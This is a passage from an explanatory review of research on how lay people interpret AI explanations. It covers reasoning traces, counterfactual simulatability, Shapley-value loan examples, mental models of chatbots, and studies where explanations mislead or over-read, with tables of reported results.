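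This test has the same problem as Dana's two sufficient reasons for refusal, where removing either one changes nothing. If a fact appears twice, removing one mention leaves the other, so the fact will seem not to matter however much the model relies on it. Traces often repeat facts this way. In a problem about sheep, most people wrongly picked a sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, which the line just before the target repeated. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the number in the correct choice, "Seattle has 20 sheep", also appeared elsewhere.

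The test also concerns the next sentence, not the final answer. Without the remark about breaking things down, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find", and it may well have reached the same total. Levy and colleagues say that readers must be able to trace dependencies in the written reasoning to read it as an account of the model's process. That seems right for anyone who wants to reconstruct the whole process, but a reader who only wants to know why the total is 540 metres could perhaps do so without tracing them.

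Accuracy also differed between the models, at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% for Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 figure is below chance, which suggests that people were not picking at random. They seem to have followed the ordinary logic of the text, but Qwen-3's next sentence often depended on something else.

### What would it say about penguins?

A more practical test is whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. This is forward simulation applied to free-text explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this version of the test, called counterfactual simulatability, with two measures, precision and generality.

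Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that "all birds can fly". A reader uses this to predict its answers to five more questions. (The model's answers here are invented.)

| Follow-up question | Reader's prediction | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can gulls fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can owls fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No |
| Can bats fly? | No prediction | Not counted |

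The explanation implies nothing about bats, so that question isn't counted. Precision is the share of the remaining predictions that match the model's answers, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The model is right about penguins, but its explanation still misled the reader about how it would answer.

Generality measures how varied the predictable questions are. It is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of them. One way to score the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common words such as "can". "Sparrows fly" and "gulls fly" share one of three distinct words, so their similarity is 1/3. Every pair in the table has this similarity, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

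A good explanation needs both precision and generality. If the model had explained only that "eagles can fly", the reader could have predicted its answers about bald eagles and golden eagles. Precision would probably be perfect, but generality would fall to 0.5 because those two questions share two of their four words.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. Precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. In one failure, GPT-4 wrote that a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than explanations written afterwards.

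An explanation's precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how factually correct and coherent people found it. Readers therefore can't tell which explanations predict well from how sensible they sound.

These figures overstate how well lay readers can predict a model's answers from its explanations. The people making the predictions had passed an entrance test and were told to work out what each explanation logically implied and to skip questions it didn't cover. Also, no group made predictions without explanations. Someone who knows the facts could predict many of GPT-4's answers, much as Celar's participants relied on what they knew about alcohol.

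### The same test with a control

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without seeing its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

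Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model. But with about 700 predictions at each stage, the two-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance, and people's confidence rose much more than that gain would justify.

The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it contained a rule the model later applied. For example, one person used a passage about free school lunches for eligible pupils to predict the model's view of who is guaranteed lunch. An explanation didn't seem to help when the follow-up question changed a condition that wasn't in the explanation. On questions of the form "If A were not B but C", people got 36% right without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Sometimes a vivid detail, such as a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, drew people away from a correct first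 guess.

### News summaries and medical advice

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so researchers had to adapt the test for longer outputs. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues split each explanation into small pieces, such as "mention the key event". They then gave the model a new input to which all the pieces applied and counted how many pieces appeared in its output. The ranges below cover explanations that GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, wrote before and after its output.

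| Task | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.81–0.89 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Medical advice | 0.51–0.59 | 0.20–0.26 |

When a model explains its medical advice, only a little over half of what the explanation leads a reader to expect appears in the model's advice on a similar case. A larger automatic test of three models found similar results, with precision of 0.66 to 0.93 for news and 0.46 to 0.66 for medicine. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that small details matter more in medicine. For example, a model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to train less hard, but if the same person mentions taking a caffeine supplement, it might tell them to stop taking it.

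The contrast is probably real, but the numbers overstate it. The researchers instructed the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract and to base the medical ones on the patient's details, so some of the gap in generality comes from the instructions. An explanation such as "include the key event" also fits nearly any news summary, which makes high precision easy to achieve there. And the software that split up the explanations did so correctly only 57% of the time for the medical ones, compared with 96% for news.

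Six students in this study checked which pieces appeared where, but no reader predicted anything, so the results show how consistent the model was with its explanations. A patient would have to notice the relevant pieces, remember them and apply them to a new case, and would presumably do worse.

### The raw text is hard going

Full reasoning traces can run to hundreds of steps, with false starts and repeated checks. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to find errors in them complained that they were long and repetitive. Several couldn't connect premises to conclusions once the model began correcting itself.

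In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) split 100 people into four groups of 25 and gave each group a different kind of text. The questions were about which events overlapped in time. One group read DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, another read summaries of them, a third read explanations written after the answer, and the last read short, correct derivations generated by a program.

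People rated whether they could follow each step without confusion, giving the raw traces 3.46 out of 5, the later explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the derivations 4.84. On a standard workload questionnaire, they also rated the raw traces higher than the summaries for mental demand (4.65 versus 2.87) and frustration (4.58 versus 2.04). Yet when Bhambri and colleagues trained other models on the four kinds of text, the raw traces gave the best results for three of the four models.

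These are all ratings, so they show that summaries are easier to read, not that they give people a more accurate picture. A tidy summary may well leave out expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, which Du and colleagues found were among the steps most likely to matter in correct solutions.

### Full trace, summary or answer alone

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how people judge answers they can't check. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

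| What people saw with the problem | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, and they judged as accurately as people who saw arguments on both sides. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them, by making them accept more answers whether right or wrong. The argument in favour of the answer fits that description better, since it raised acceptance of both. But with 25 people in each group, most of these differences could be due to chance, so we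 can't reliably rank the displays. People in every group still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

The trace's effect seems to depend on whether people could follow it. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the full traces, the lowest share of any display, and for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which another model had written afterwards. When people said a trace had helped, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they said it hadn't. They apparently took a trace that made sense to them as a sign that the answer was right, although it was only a weak sign.

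People show the same habit with AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), six participants justified accepting a wrong result by saying the process had seemed reasonable.

So far, rewriting a model's reasoning for readers has improved their opinion of it more than their ability to judge its answers. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gave some of its 80 participants longer solutions to mathematics problems, with steps they could check one by one. These participants found the solutions more useful and easier to use than ordinary traces, but were no better at judging the answers or correcting mistakes.

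*Graphionale* (2026) presented the reasoning as a graph instead of plain text. On verbal problems, the graph made people less likely to trust wrong answers and better at correcting errors, but they were less satisfied with it. On visual puzzles, they liked the graph more but were worse at knowing when to trust the model. In both cases, people preferred the display that helped them less.

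## How do people form a picture of the whole model from single cases?

A feature attribution, a counterfactual and a chatbot's written reasoning each explain one output. To predict how the model would treat somebody else, people have to generalise, and they usually do so quickly and from very few cases. In one experiment, non-experts who had studied a table of explained loan decisions got about a third of their predictions about new loans right, compared with nearly a quarter expected from guessing.

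### Plus ten for one applicant, minus ten for the next

An invented model uses only two entries on a loan form: whether the applicant has defaulted before and whether she is self-employed. Half the applicants have a past default, half are self-employed, and the two are independent. The model gives a risk score of 60 to applicants with exactly one of these traits and 20 to everyone else, so the average score is 40.

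To compute an applicant's Shapley values, start from this average, reveal the two entries one at a time in both possible orders, and average the changes that each entry makes. Ann has a past default and isn't self-employed, so she scores 60. Revealing her default first changes nothing, because people with a default score 60 or 20 equally often and still average 40. Revealing it second takes the score from 40 to 60. Her default therefore contributes

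$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[(40-40)+(60-40)] = +10.$$

Beth has a past default too, but she is self-employed and scores 20. For her, the same entry contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[(40-40)+(20-40)] = -10.$$

| Past default | Self-employed | Risk score | Contribution of the default entry | Contribution of the employment entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (Ann) | No | 60 | +10 | +10 |
| Yes (Beth) | Yes | 20 | −10 | −10 |
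| No | Yes | 60 | +10 | +10 |
| No | No | 20 | −10 | −10 |

Every number in the table is correct, but someone who sees only Ann's explanation will probably conclude that a past default raises the risk score by 10. That is false as a general rule, since people with and without a default both average 40. If she also assumes that changing an entry to its opposite reverses its effect, she will wrongly predict 40 for Beth, 20 for a self-employed applicant with no default, and 40 for an applicant who is not self-employed and has no default.

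Seeing more cases helps a user only if she notices that the default entry's contribution changes sign and works out what the sign depends on. If she averages the contributions instead, she may conclude that the entry doesn't matter, because its average across the four kinds of applicant is zero. But changing that entry alone always moves the score by 40 points.

No bank would want a model this extreme, but the effect of one entry can easily depend on another, as with Dana's late payments and her low income.

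### Sixteen loans at a time

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether people can understand the whole model from explanations like Ann's. Participants played private lenders on an invented website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the model's predicted risk of default. Red cells marked values that raised the prediction relative to the average of 32%, and blue cells marked values that lowered it. Pointing at a cell showed its exact Shapley value. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 points. Participants could also load another 16 requests or make up an applicant and see the prediction.

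The model was a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote on the outcome. It used only seven entries, each with two to four possible values, but these allow 384 different applicants. One table could show at most about 4% of them.

Forty people recruited through a university took part over a video call with a supervisor. Another 107, all required to have a degree, took part alone through Prolific. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 (able to name the entries the model uses) to 7 (knowing how much each value counts and how the entries interact). The Prolific group first spent up to five minutes with a table without explanations.

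| Average self-rating after... | Supervised (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| predicting eight new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In six of the test's eight questions, participants chose which of five ranges, such as 0–20%, contained the model's prediction for a new applicant. In the other two, they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. The supervised group got 2.85 right on average and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

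This is a poor result for people who had rated their understanding above the middle of the scale, but they had learned something. Their answers were on average 1.07 and 1.22 ranges away from the right one, compared with 1.7 for guessing. They seem to have known roughly who was risky, but little about the degree of risk.

Nobody took the test before seeing the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they improved anyone's predictions. The crowd workers' self-ratings rose by 0.42 after they saw the explanations, but by then they had also spent longer with the table.

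Chromik and colleagues conclude that participants showed the illusion of explanatory depth. The supervised group lost confidence when they had to write an explanation, much as people do when asked to explain how a zipper works. The crowd workers' self-ratings hardly moved while they wrote, or while they were getting most of the test wrong, and fell only when they saw their marks. Almost anyone would lower a self-rating after learning that they had got three out of eight. The crowd workers did overrate themselves, but they learned this from their marks, which a bank's customers never get, rather than by reflecting on what they knew. The crowd workers may have put in less thought, since they explored the explanations for 3.8 minutes on average and the supervised group for 9.8.

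### Hunting for a rule

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, which gives some idea of how people generalise. They began with the colours. One went down the table column by column, looking for "global heuristics that always apply". Another sorted the rows and kept loading new ones. He soon said that credit history matched the prediction whatever else was on the form, but a few tables later he found an applicant who didn't fit this rule.

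Participants reasoned mostly from exceptions like this one. When they spotted an oddly coloured cell, they often copied that applicant into the form for made-up cases and changed one entry at a time, or compared two similar applicants to find the difference that mattered. These are good methods; for example, changing Ann's employment status in the invented model above would show that the rule about defaults is false.

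Participants later struggled to turn what they had seen into something they could remember. One noted that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk but missed that another factor, such as gender, also mattered. Some assumed that effects run steadily in one direction, so two dependents must count for more than none. When the table contradicted them, they called the AI illogical. Some said they couldn't tell when an exception was worth generalising from.

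Six people are too few to show how common any of this is, but it fits what psychologists know about judgement. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) lists biases that can distort what lay users infer from explanations. People neglect how many cases support a claim, and they treat examples that come easily to mind as more typical than they are. An odd case is useful for finding an interaction, but it is a bad basis for a rule because it is both memorable and rare.

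### Strengths first or weaknesses first

The order of the cases matters too. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) had students check whether a kitchen's staff followed a set of rules, such as not using pineapples on more than three days a week. The students searched 30 cooking videos with an AI tool that recognised actions, objects and places. The tool recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Four rules depended on things it recognised well and four on things it recognised badly, and the researchers varied which four came first. About half of the 110 students also saw explanations, including the stretches of video that had led the tool to its answer.

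Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules than students who saw its strengths first. They also underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at, and were less sure of those estimates. The two groups did not differ significantly in their estimates for the things it was bad at.

Nourani and colleagues attribute the extra mistakes to automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. That is plausible, and among students given explanations, those who saw the model's strengths first said they used the explanations more. But both groups ran about the same number of searches per rule, so the evidence that one group checked less is indirect.

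Explanations didn't remove the effect of order or help students predict what the tool would do. Asked whether it would match each of 12 video frames to a search, students got 59.9% right with explanations and 60.1% without. Students who had explanations ran fewer searches per rule, which could mean that the explanations saved them work or that the students stopped looking too soon. They were also more confident, much like the volunteers who read GPT-4's explanations in Hong and Roth's experiment.

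*To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested a debugging exercise meant to help people judge when to rely on an AI. The exercise gave no clear benefit, and the paper cautions that showing people a system's weaknesses may anchor them on a low opinion of it, so that they rely on it too little. Designers can choose which cases a new user sees first, but a loan applicant starts with her own case, which is probably a refusal if she is reading an explanation.

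### What one answer implies about the next

People using a chatbot mostly want to know which questions it will get right, and they judge this from the answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalization function. They write it as $b(x \mid x', f)$, a person's belief that model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly after seeing its answer to another question $x'$.

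A more capable model can serve people worse if its abilities don't follow the pattern they expect. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Suppose a user works out the first model's limits, gives it ten arithmetic questions, and gets ten right answers. She assumes the second model can do all mathematics, so she gives it ten questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, and gets 20 right answers out of 30. The second model has a lower success rate even though it can do everything the first can. But it also gives her twice as many right answers, so whether she is worse off depends on how much harm the ten wrong ones do.

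To find out how people generalise, the researchers used questions from 79 sets of test problems, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. Participants on Prolific estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how an unnamed model had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. This produced 18,972 pairs of estimates.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, shouldn't affect anyone's view of whether the model can add. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's beliefs, and used those more often. BERT predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which suggests that wrong answers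 affect beliefs more often. The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. A wrong answer to an easy question about colours should lower people's opinion of the model's chemistry, while a right answer should do little to raise it.

People also generalise in fairly similar ways. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified the one that did 81% of the time. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right were correct 60% of the time.

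These shared habits fail when a model's abilities are uneven. Llama-2, one of the models tested, correctly identified what Hume thought morality was based on. This made people more confident that it could tell which of two people had done something clearly wrong, one who stabbed somebody or one who took away a son's games for skipping school, but it got that question wrong. It also correctly tracked the positions of three football players through a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem.

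Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their results matched people's expectations. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is the person's belief, the score for one question is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers count. They rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, which suits a user who would rely on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. With $\alpha = 99$, for a user who wants to be 99% sure, it came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392.

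They conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes are costly. But the gap in scores behind this conclusion is tiny, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs and BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. It is more striking that all the scores are so low. At $\alpha = 99$, the score is close to the average doubt people would have about questions the model gets wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that people would give the model roughly a 60% chance of getting those questions right, and this was nearly as true of Alpaca as of GPT-4.

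All eight models are now long out of date, and so are their specific mistakes. People's habits of inference may change more slowly. But participants saw a single answer from a model they couldn't identify, while regular users have seen thousands from a model they know.

### Judging a machine as if it were a person

People may have these habits because they expect AI to find the same things hard that humans do. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people read too much into an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy and its successes on tasks humans find hard. Such results would be informative about a person, since someone who can't add probably can't do calculus, but an AI may fail at something trivial and still be good overall.

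Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), when an unhelpful answer looked less like what a human would have said, users trusted the AI less and used it less, even though the answer was no less informative than other unhelpful answers.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence against this. That is hard to reconcile with Vafa and colleagues' result, because people with this expectation should change their minds about every question after seeing one answer. Perhaps one answer is too little evidence to sway most people, or perhaps they distinguish more sharply between arithmetic and television comedies than between the tasks in the earlier experiment.

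People project their own preferences onto AI models, as well as human abilities. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what a generative AI would choose in economic decisions. They expected it to choose as other people would and as they would themselves. Their own choices influenced these predictions about as much as they influenced predictions about other people. Participants with more experience of generative AI did not predict its choices any better.

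Wrong guesses may matter more now that AI agents act on people's computers. In their proposal for a workshop called *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) give the example of a programmer who keeps a list of files that should stay out of shared code. He assumes that his coding agent can't read those files either, so he sends private data to another company. They also point out that researchers elicit mental models in different ways, from interviews and drawings to prediction tests, which makes the results hard to compare.

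### Carrying the rule into the world

Besides misjudging the model, people can also apply what they believe about it to the world. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested this in *Expl(AI)ned* with 607 lay people who played an investment game. In each round, a player could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower. If the borrower repaid, the player ended up with 20, and otherwise with nothing. The borrowers were real people who had already chosen whether to repay, and the player saw ten of each borrower's traits, such as how patient, competitive or agreeable they were.

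Players made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI that predicted whether each borrower would repay, then the first ten again without help. A comparison group saw only the predictions, while the other group also saw coloured bars showing how far each trait had pushed the prediction up or down. The table gives the percentage of decisions that earned the player the most money.

| Group | Alone, before | With the AI | Alone, after |
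|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3 | 63.1 | 62.7 |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7 | 57.5 | 56.5 |

The explanations made people worse at the game, and they stayed worse after the AI was removed. Much of the harm came from one trait, competitiveness. The bars showed that being very competitive counted against a borrower, which players already suspected. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, investing was the better choice, but players with explanations refused 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those without. The prediction had already taken competitiveness into account, so the players who refused after seeing explanations were in effect counting it twice.

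Players learned only part of what the bars showed. At the start, they relied most on agreeableness, which hardly mattered according to the bars. They gave it 45% less weight while the bars were on the screen, then went back to their old view. Their reliance on competitiveness and patience, where the bars matched their existing view, stayed higher. Players who saw only predictions showed no significant change of this kind.

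In a second study, Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs directly. The 153 participants were real estate professionals, experts on the task but not on AI. They estimated how much a balcony, the city and the local share of Green voters added to the price of flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. Those who then saw an AI's predictions with explanations changed their estimates by €299 per square metre on average, compared with about €165 for those who saw predictions without explanations or no predictions at all. Participants changed their estimates about 50% more when an explanation pointed in the same direction as their existing belief, but this difference was clear only for beliefs held with confidence.

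Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because a rational learner wouldn't give evidence more weight for confirming what they already believe. That label may be too harsh for an expert with good grounds for a belief, who can reasonably take a contradiction as a sign that the system is mistaken. But the lay players had no such grounds for relying on agreeableness.

The experts then priced a flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern city with a very different housing market. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the explanations had shown a high Green vote adding about €650 per square metre and a low one subtracting about €610. Experts who had seen those explanations priced the Chemnitz flat at €6,092 on average if its district voted Green and €3,140 if it didn't, a gap more than twice as large as the one in the explanations. Among experts who had worked without an AI, the gap was about €480.

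These averages come from at most a few dozen experts in each group, and the difference for Green districts was only marginally significant. The prices weren't measurably less accurate. Still, the experts applied a pattern from two western cities somewhere the AI had never made a prediction, as Ann's reader did with past defaults.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

The explanations in the investment game described the model accurately. Inaccurate ones might do more harm, especially when the AI's answers are correct, because the reader then has no wrong answer to raise suspicion. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 160 people who learned to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. Participants classified six photographs alone, 12 with or without help from an AI, and six more alone. The AI's answers were always correct, but for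 one group its explanations cited features of the wrong style, for instance calling a mark of Art Deco typical of Art Nouveau.

| Help with the 12 photographs | Correct with help (%) | Correct alone, afterwards (%) | Score for describing the styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
| Answer only | 87.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 |

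Spitzer and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that wrong explanations impair people's ability to do the task on their own. Afterwards, people who had read wrong explanations scored nine points lower than people who had read correct ones, or about half a photograph out of six, and the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.085). The group with wrong explanations did about as well as people who had seen only the answers and 12 points better than people who had had no help, so seeing 12 correctly labelled buildings evidently helped them more than the wrong explanations hurt.

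Participants' own descriptions of each style are better evidence of harm. A language model scored them, and participants who had read wrong explanations did significantly worse than those who had seen only answers. They also did slightly worse than those who had no help, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Similarly, some people sorted Baer and colleagues' curves correctly and then named the wrong rule, but in this study participants had been given a wrong rule.

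Unlike many readers, participants had some protection from wrong explanations because they had read correct descriptions of the three styles at the start and could reopen them while working with the AI. However, they saw the final photographs only minutes after the last explanation, so it is unknown whether those who read wrong explanations would still have mixed up the styles a month later.

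## What do people read into an explanation that it does not say?

People can read an accurate explanation correctly and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. They may generalise from one applicant to all applicants, but they also read too much into what it says about a single applicant, for instance by treating Dana's list of contributions as a list of things to change. When researchers ask a question that an explanation can't answer, and offer "cannot tell" as an option, most people choose another answer.

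### Easy to read, easy to over-read

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in the UK explanations of a model that predicted whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The model used up to seven measurements, such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning.

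Everyone saw four kinds of explanation, each about a different person and disease. The first was the model itself, drawn as a decision tree or written out as a formula. The second was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. The third was a "decision surface", a chart of how one person's prediction would change as two measurements varied. The fourth was a counterfactual, for example that the person would have been low-risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29.

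Participants judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement was about something the explanation contained, and the other was about something it left open, such as whether glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven measurements. A decision surface for those two can't show how they compare with the other five.

| Explanation | Correct about what it contained (%) | Recognised what it left open (%) |
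|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85 | about 24 |
| Importance chart | 68 | about 20 |
| Counterfactual | 53 | 39 |
| The model itself | 50 | about 27 |

(The approximate figures are estimated from the study's regression results.) Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. For three of the four explanations, people did worse than that at recognising what was missing, so they thought they had an answer rather than guessing.

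People read too much into both charts significantly more often than into counterfactuals, which supports Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations people find easiest to read are also the most misleading. But people read too much into the model itself about as often as into the charts, even though it was the hardest to read.

The statements also differed in difficulty. To judge the ones about the counterfactual, people had to realize that it described the *smallest* change that would alter the prediction, so changing BMI alone would not be enough. One supposedly unanswerable statement was that blood pressure had the most impact on a person's prediction, but participants could see the whole decision tree and could reasonably have argued for an answer. Another was that a higher BMI and age would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The importance chart doesn't show this, but many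 people would believe it anyway.

For the importance chart and the model itself, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than people who recognised that they couldn't tell. People who did well on questions about what the explanations contained were not significantly better at recognising what was missing, so an ordinary comprehension quiz would not have identified those who read too much into the explanations.

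### Nine people read Alex's explanations

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning to find out how these errors arise. The interviews were about Alex, an invented customer who wanted a higher credit card limit. He needed a score of 50 out of 100, but a small neural network gave him 31 based on six inputs, such as his number of loans and the share of payments he had made on time.

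The interviewees read three instance-level explanations. The first was a bar chart of each entry's contribution, like Dana's feature attribution. The second was a counterfactual with the smallest changes that would get Alex the higher limit. The third was a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, each showing how his score would change if one entry varied and the others stayed the same. After each explanation, the interviewers asked the same four questions. The numbers below show how many of the nine people relied on an unsupported assumption to answer.

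| Question about Alex | Contributions | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three entries had the biggest impact on his score? | answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did the current value of an entry help or hurt his score? | answerable | 4 | 6 |
| Would increasing an entry raise or lower his score? | 4 | 1 | answerable |
| What could he change to score 50? | 3 | answerable | answerable |

The typical mistake with the bar chart was to read a contribution as advice. One person saw three negative contributions and reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them". But a negative contribution can come from a value that is too high. Dana's loan amount contributed −3, and this reasoning would wrongly lead her to ask for a larger loan.

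Seven people assumed that the entries changed in the counterfactual were the most important ones. But the smallest successful change depends on how far the applicant is from the threshold. If Dana had scored 49, borrowing slightly less might have been enough, even though the loan amount counted least against her.

When shown the curves, all nine people judged each factor's importance by the shape of its curve. One said that "on-time payment rate has the steepest curve" and so had affected the result most. But a steep curve shows how the score would change at other values. Even with a steep curve, an average payment record might have done little to move Alex's score away from the average.

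This last mistake depends partly on what "impact" means. In everyday English, an entry that could change the score a lot has a big impact, so the steepest curve is a sensible answer. People were also asked to answer from the explanation alone, which may have led them to assume it contained an answer.

All nine people assumed that they could add up the effects of changing several entries. The paper lists this as something the curves support, but the sum is wrong when entries interact. In the earlier invented model, Ann, the applicant with a past default, has a risk score of 60. Removing her default would lower it by 40 points, and so would making her self-employed. Adding these effects gives a score of −20, but making both changes would leave her score at 60.

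### Why more explanations didn't correct them

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", adapting a software engineering term for simplifications that hide complicated details people turn out to need. The bar chart doesn't show that each contribution comes from a comparison with an average applicant. Alex can see which entries lowered his score without knowing this, but he needs to know it to work out what to change. Whether the chart is leaky therefore depends on the question. The interviewees rarely noticed when they had moved from one kind of question to the other, and they filled in the missing details with their own guesses.

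Participants then saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which had the information for all four questions. Many picked a favourite explanation and used it for everything. One participant had ranked the entries from the curves, saw that the bar chart seemed to give the same ranking, and took this as confirmation that curves show importance. Another dismissed the bar chart because "it doesn't make sense to me what the decrease and increase are for".

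A chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question also didn't reliably correct people. It didn't tell them why their earlier explanation had been unsuitable. One person was looking at Alex's contributions when the chatbot showed a ranking for the whole model, and found the difference "very confusing". Another read about contributions and still believed the entries in the counterfactual must be the important ones.

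The paper doesn't report how many people corrected themselves at either stage. Everyone had already defended their answers aloud, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. The interviews therefore show that additional explanations can fail to correct a misreading, but not how often.

### Explaining the limit, then answering the question

Explanation Navigator, the system that gives the paper its title, is a chatbot with an additional check. It identifies what the user wants to know and compares this with a written description of what the current explanation can and can't show. If the two don't match, it tells the user why and then presents an explanation that answers the question. This follows research on correcting misconceptions, which found that people learn more from a text that covers what is wrong with a mistaken belief as well as the correct account.

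The researchers tested it online with 316 people. About half saw contributions and the other half saw curves. One group saw only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. A second group used a chatbot that explained the limits but offered no other explanation, and a third used the full system. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. The correct answer to six of these questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

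| Correct on the unanswerable questions (%) | Contributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7 | 16.4 |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 49.7 | 34.3 |
| Full system | 65.7 | 60.6 |

Explaining the limits raised accuracy by 21 points for contributions and 18 for curves. The full system raised it by 37 and 44 points, significantly more than explaining the limits alone. These are large effects for about seven minutes of conversation.

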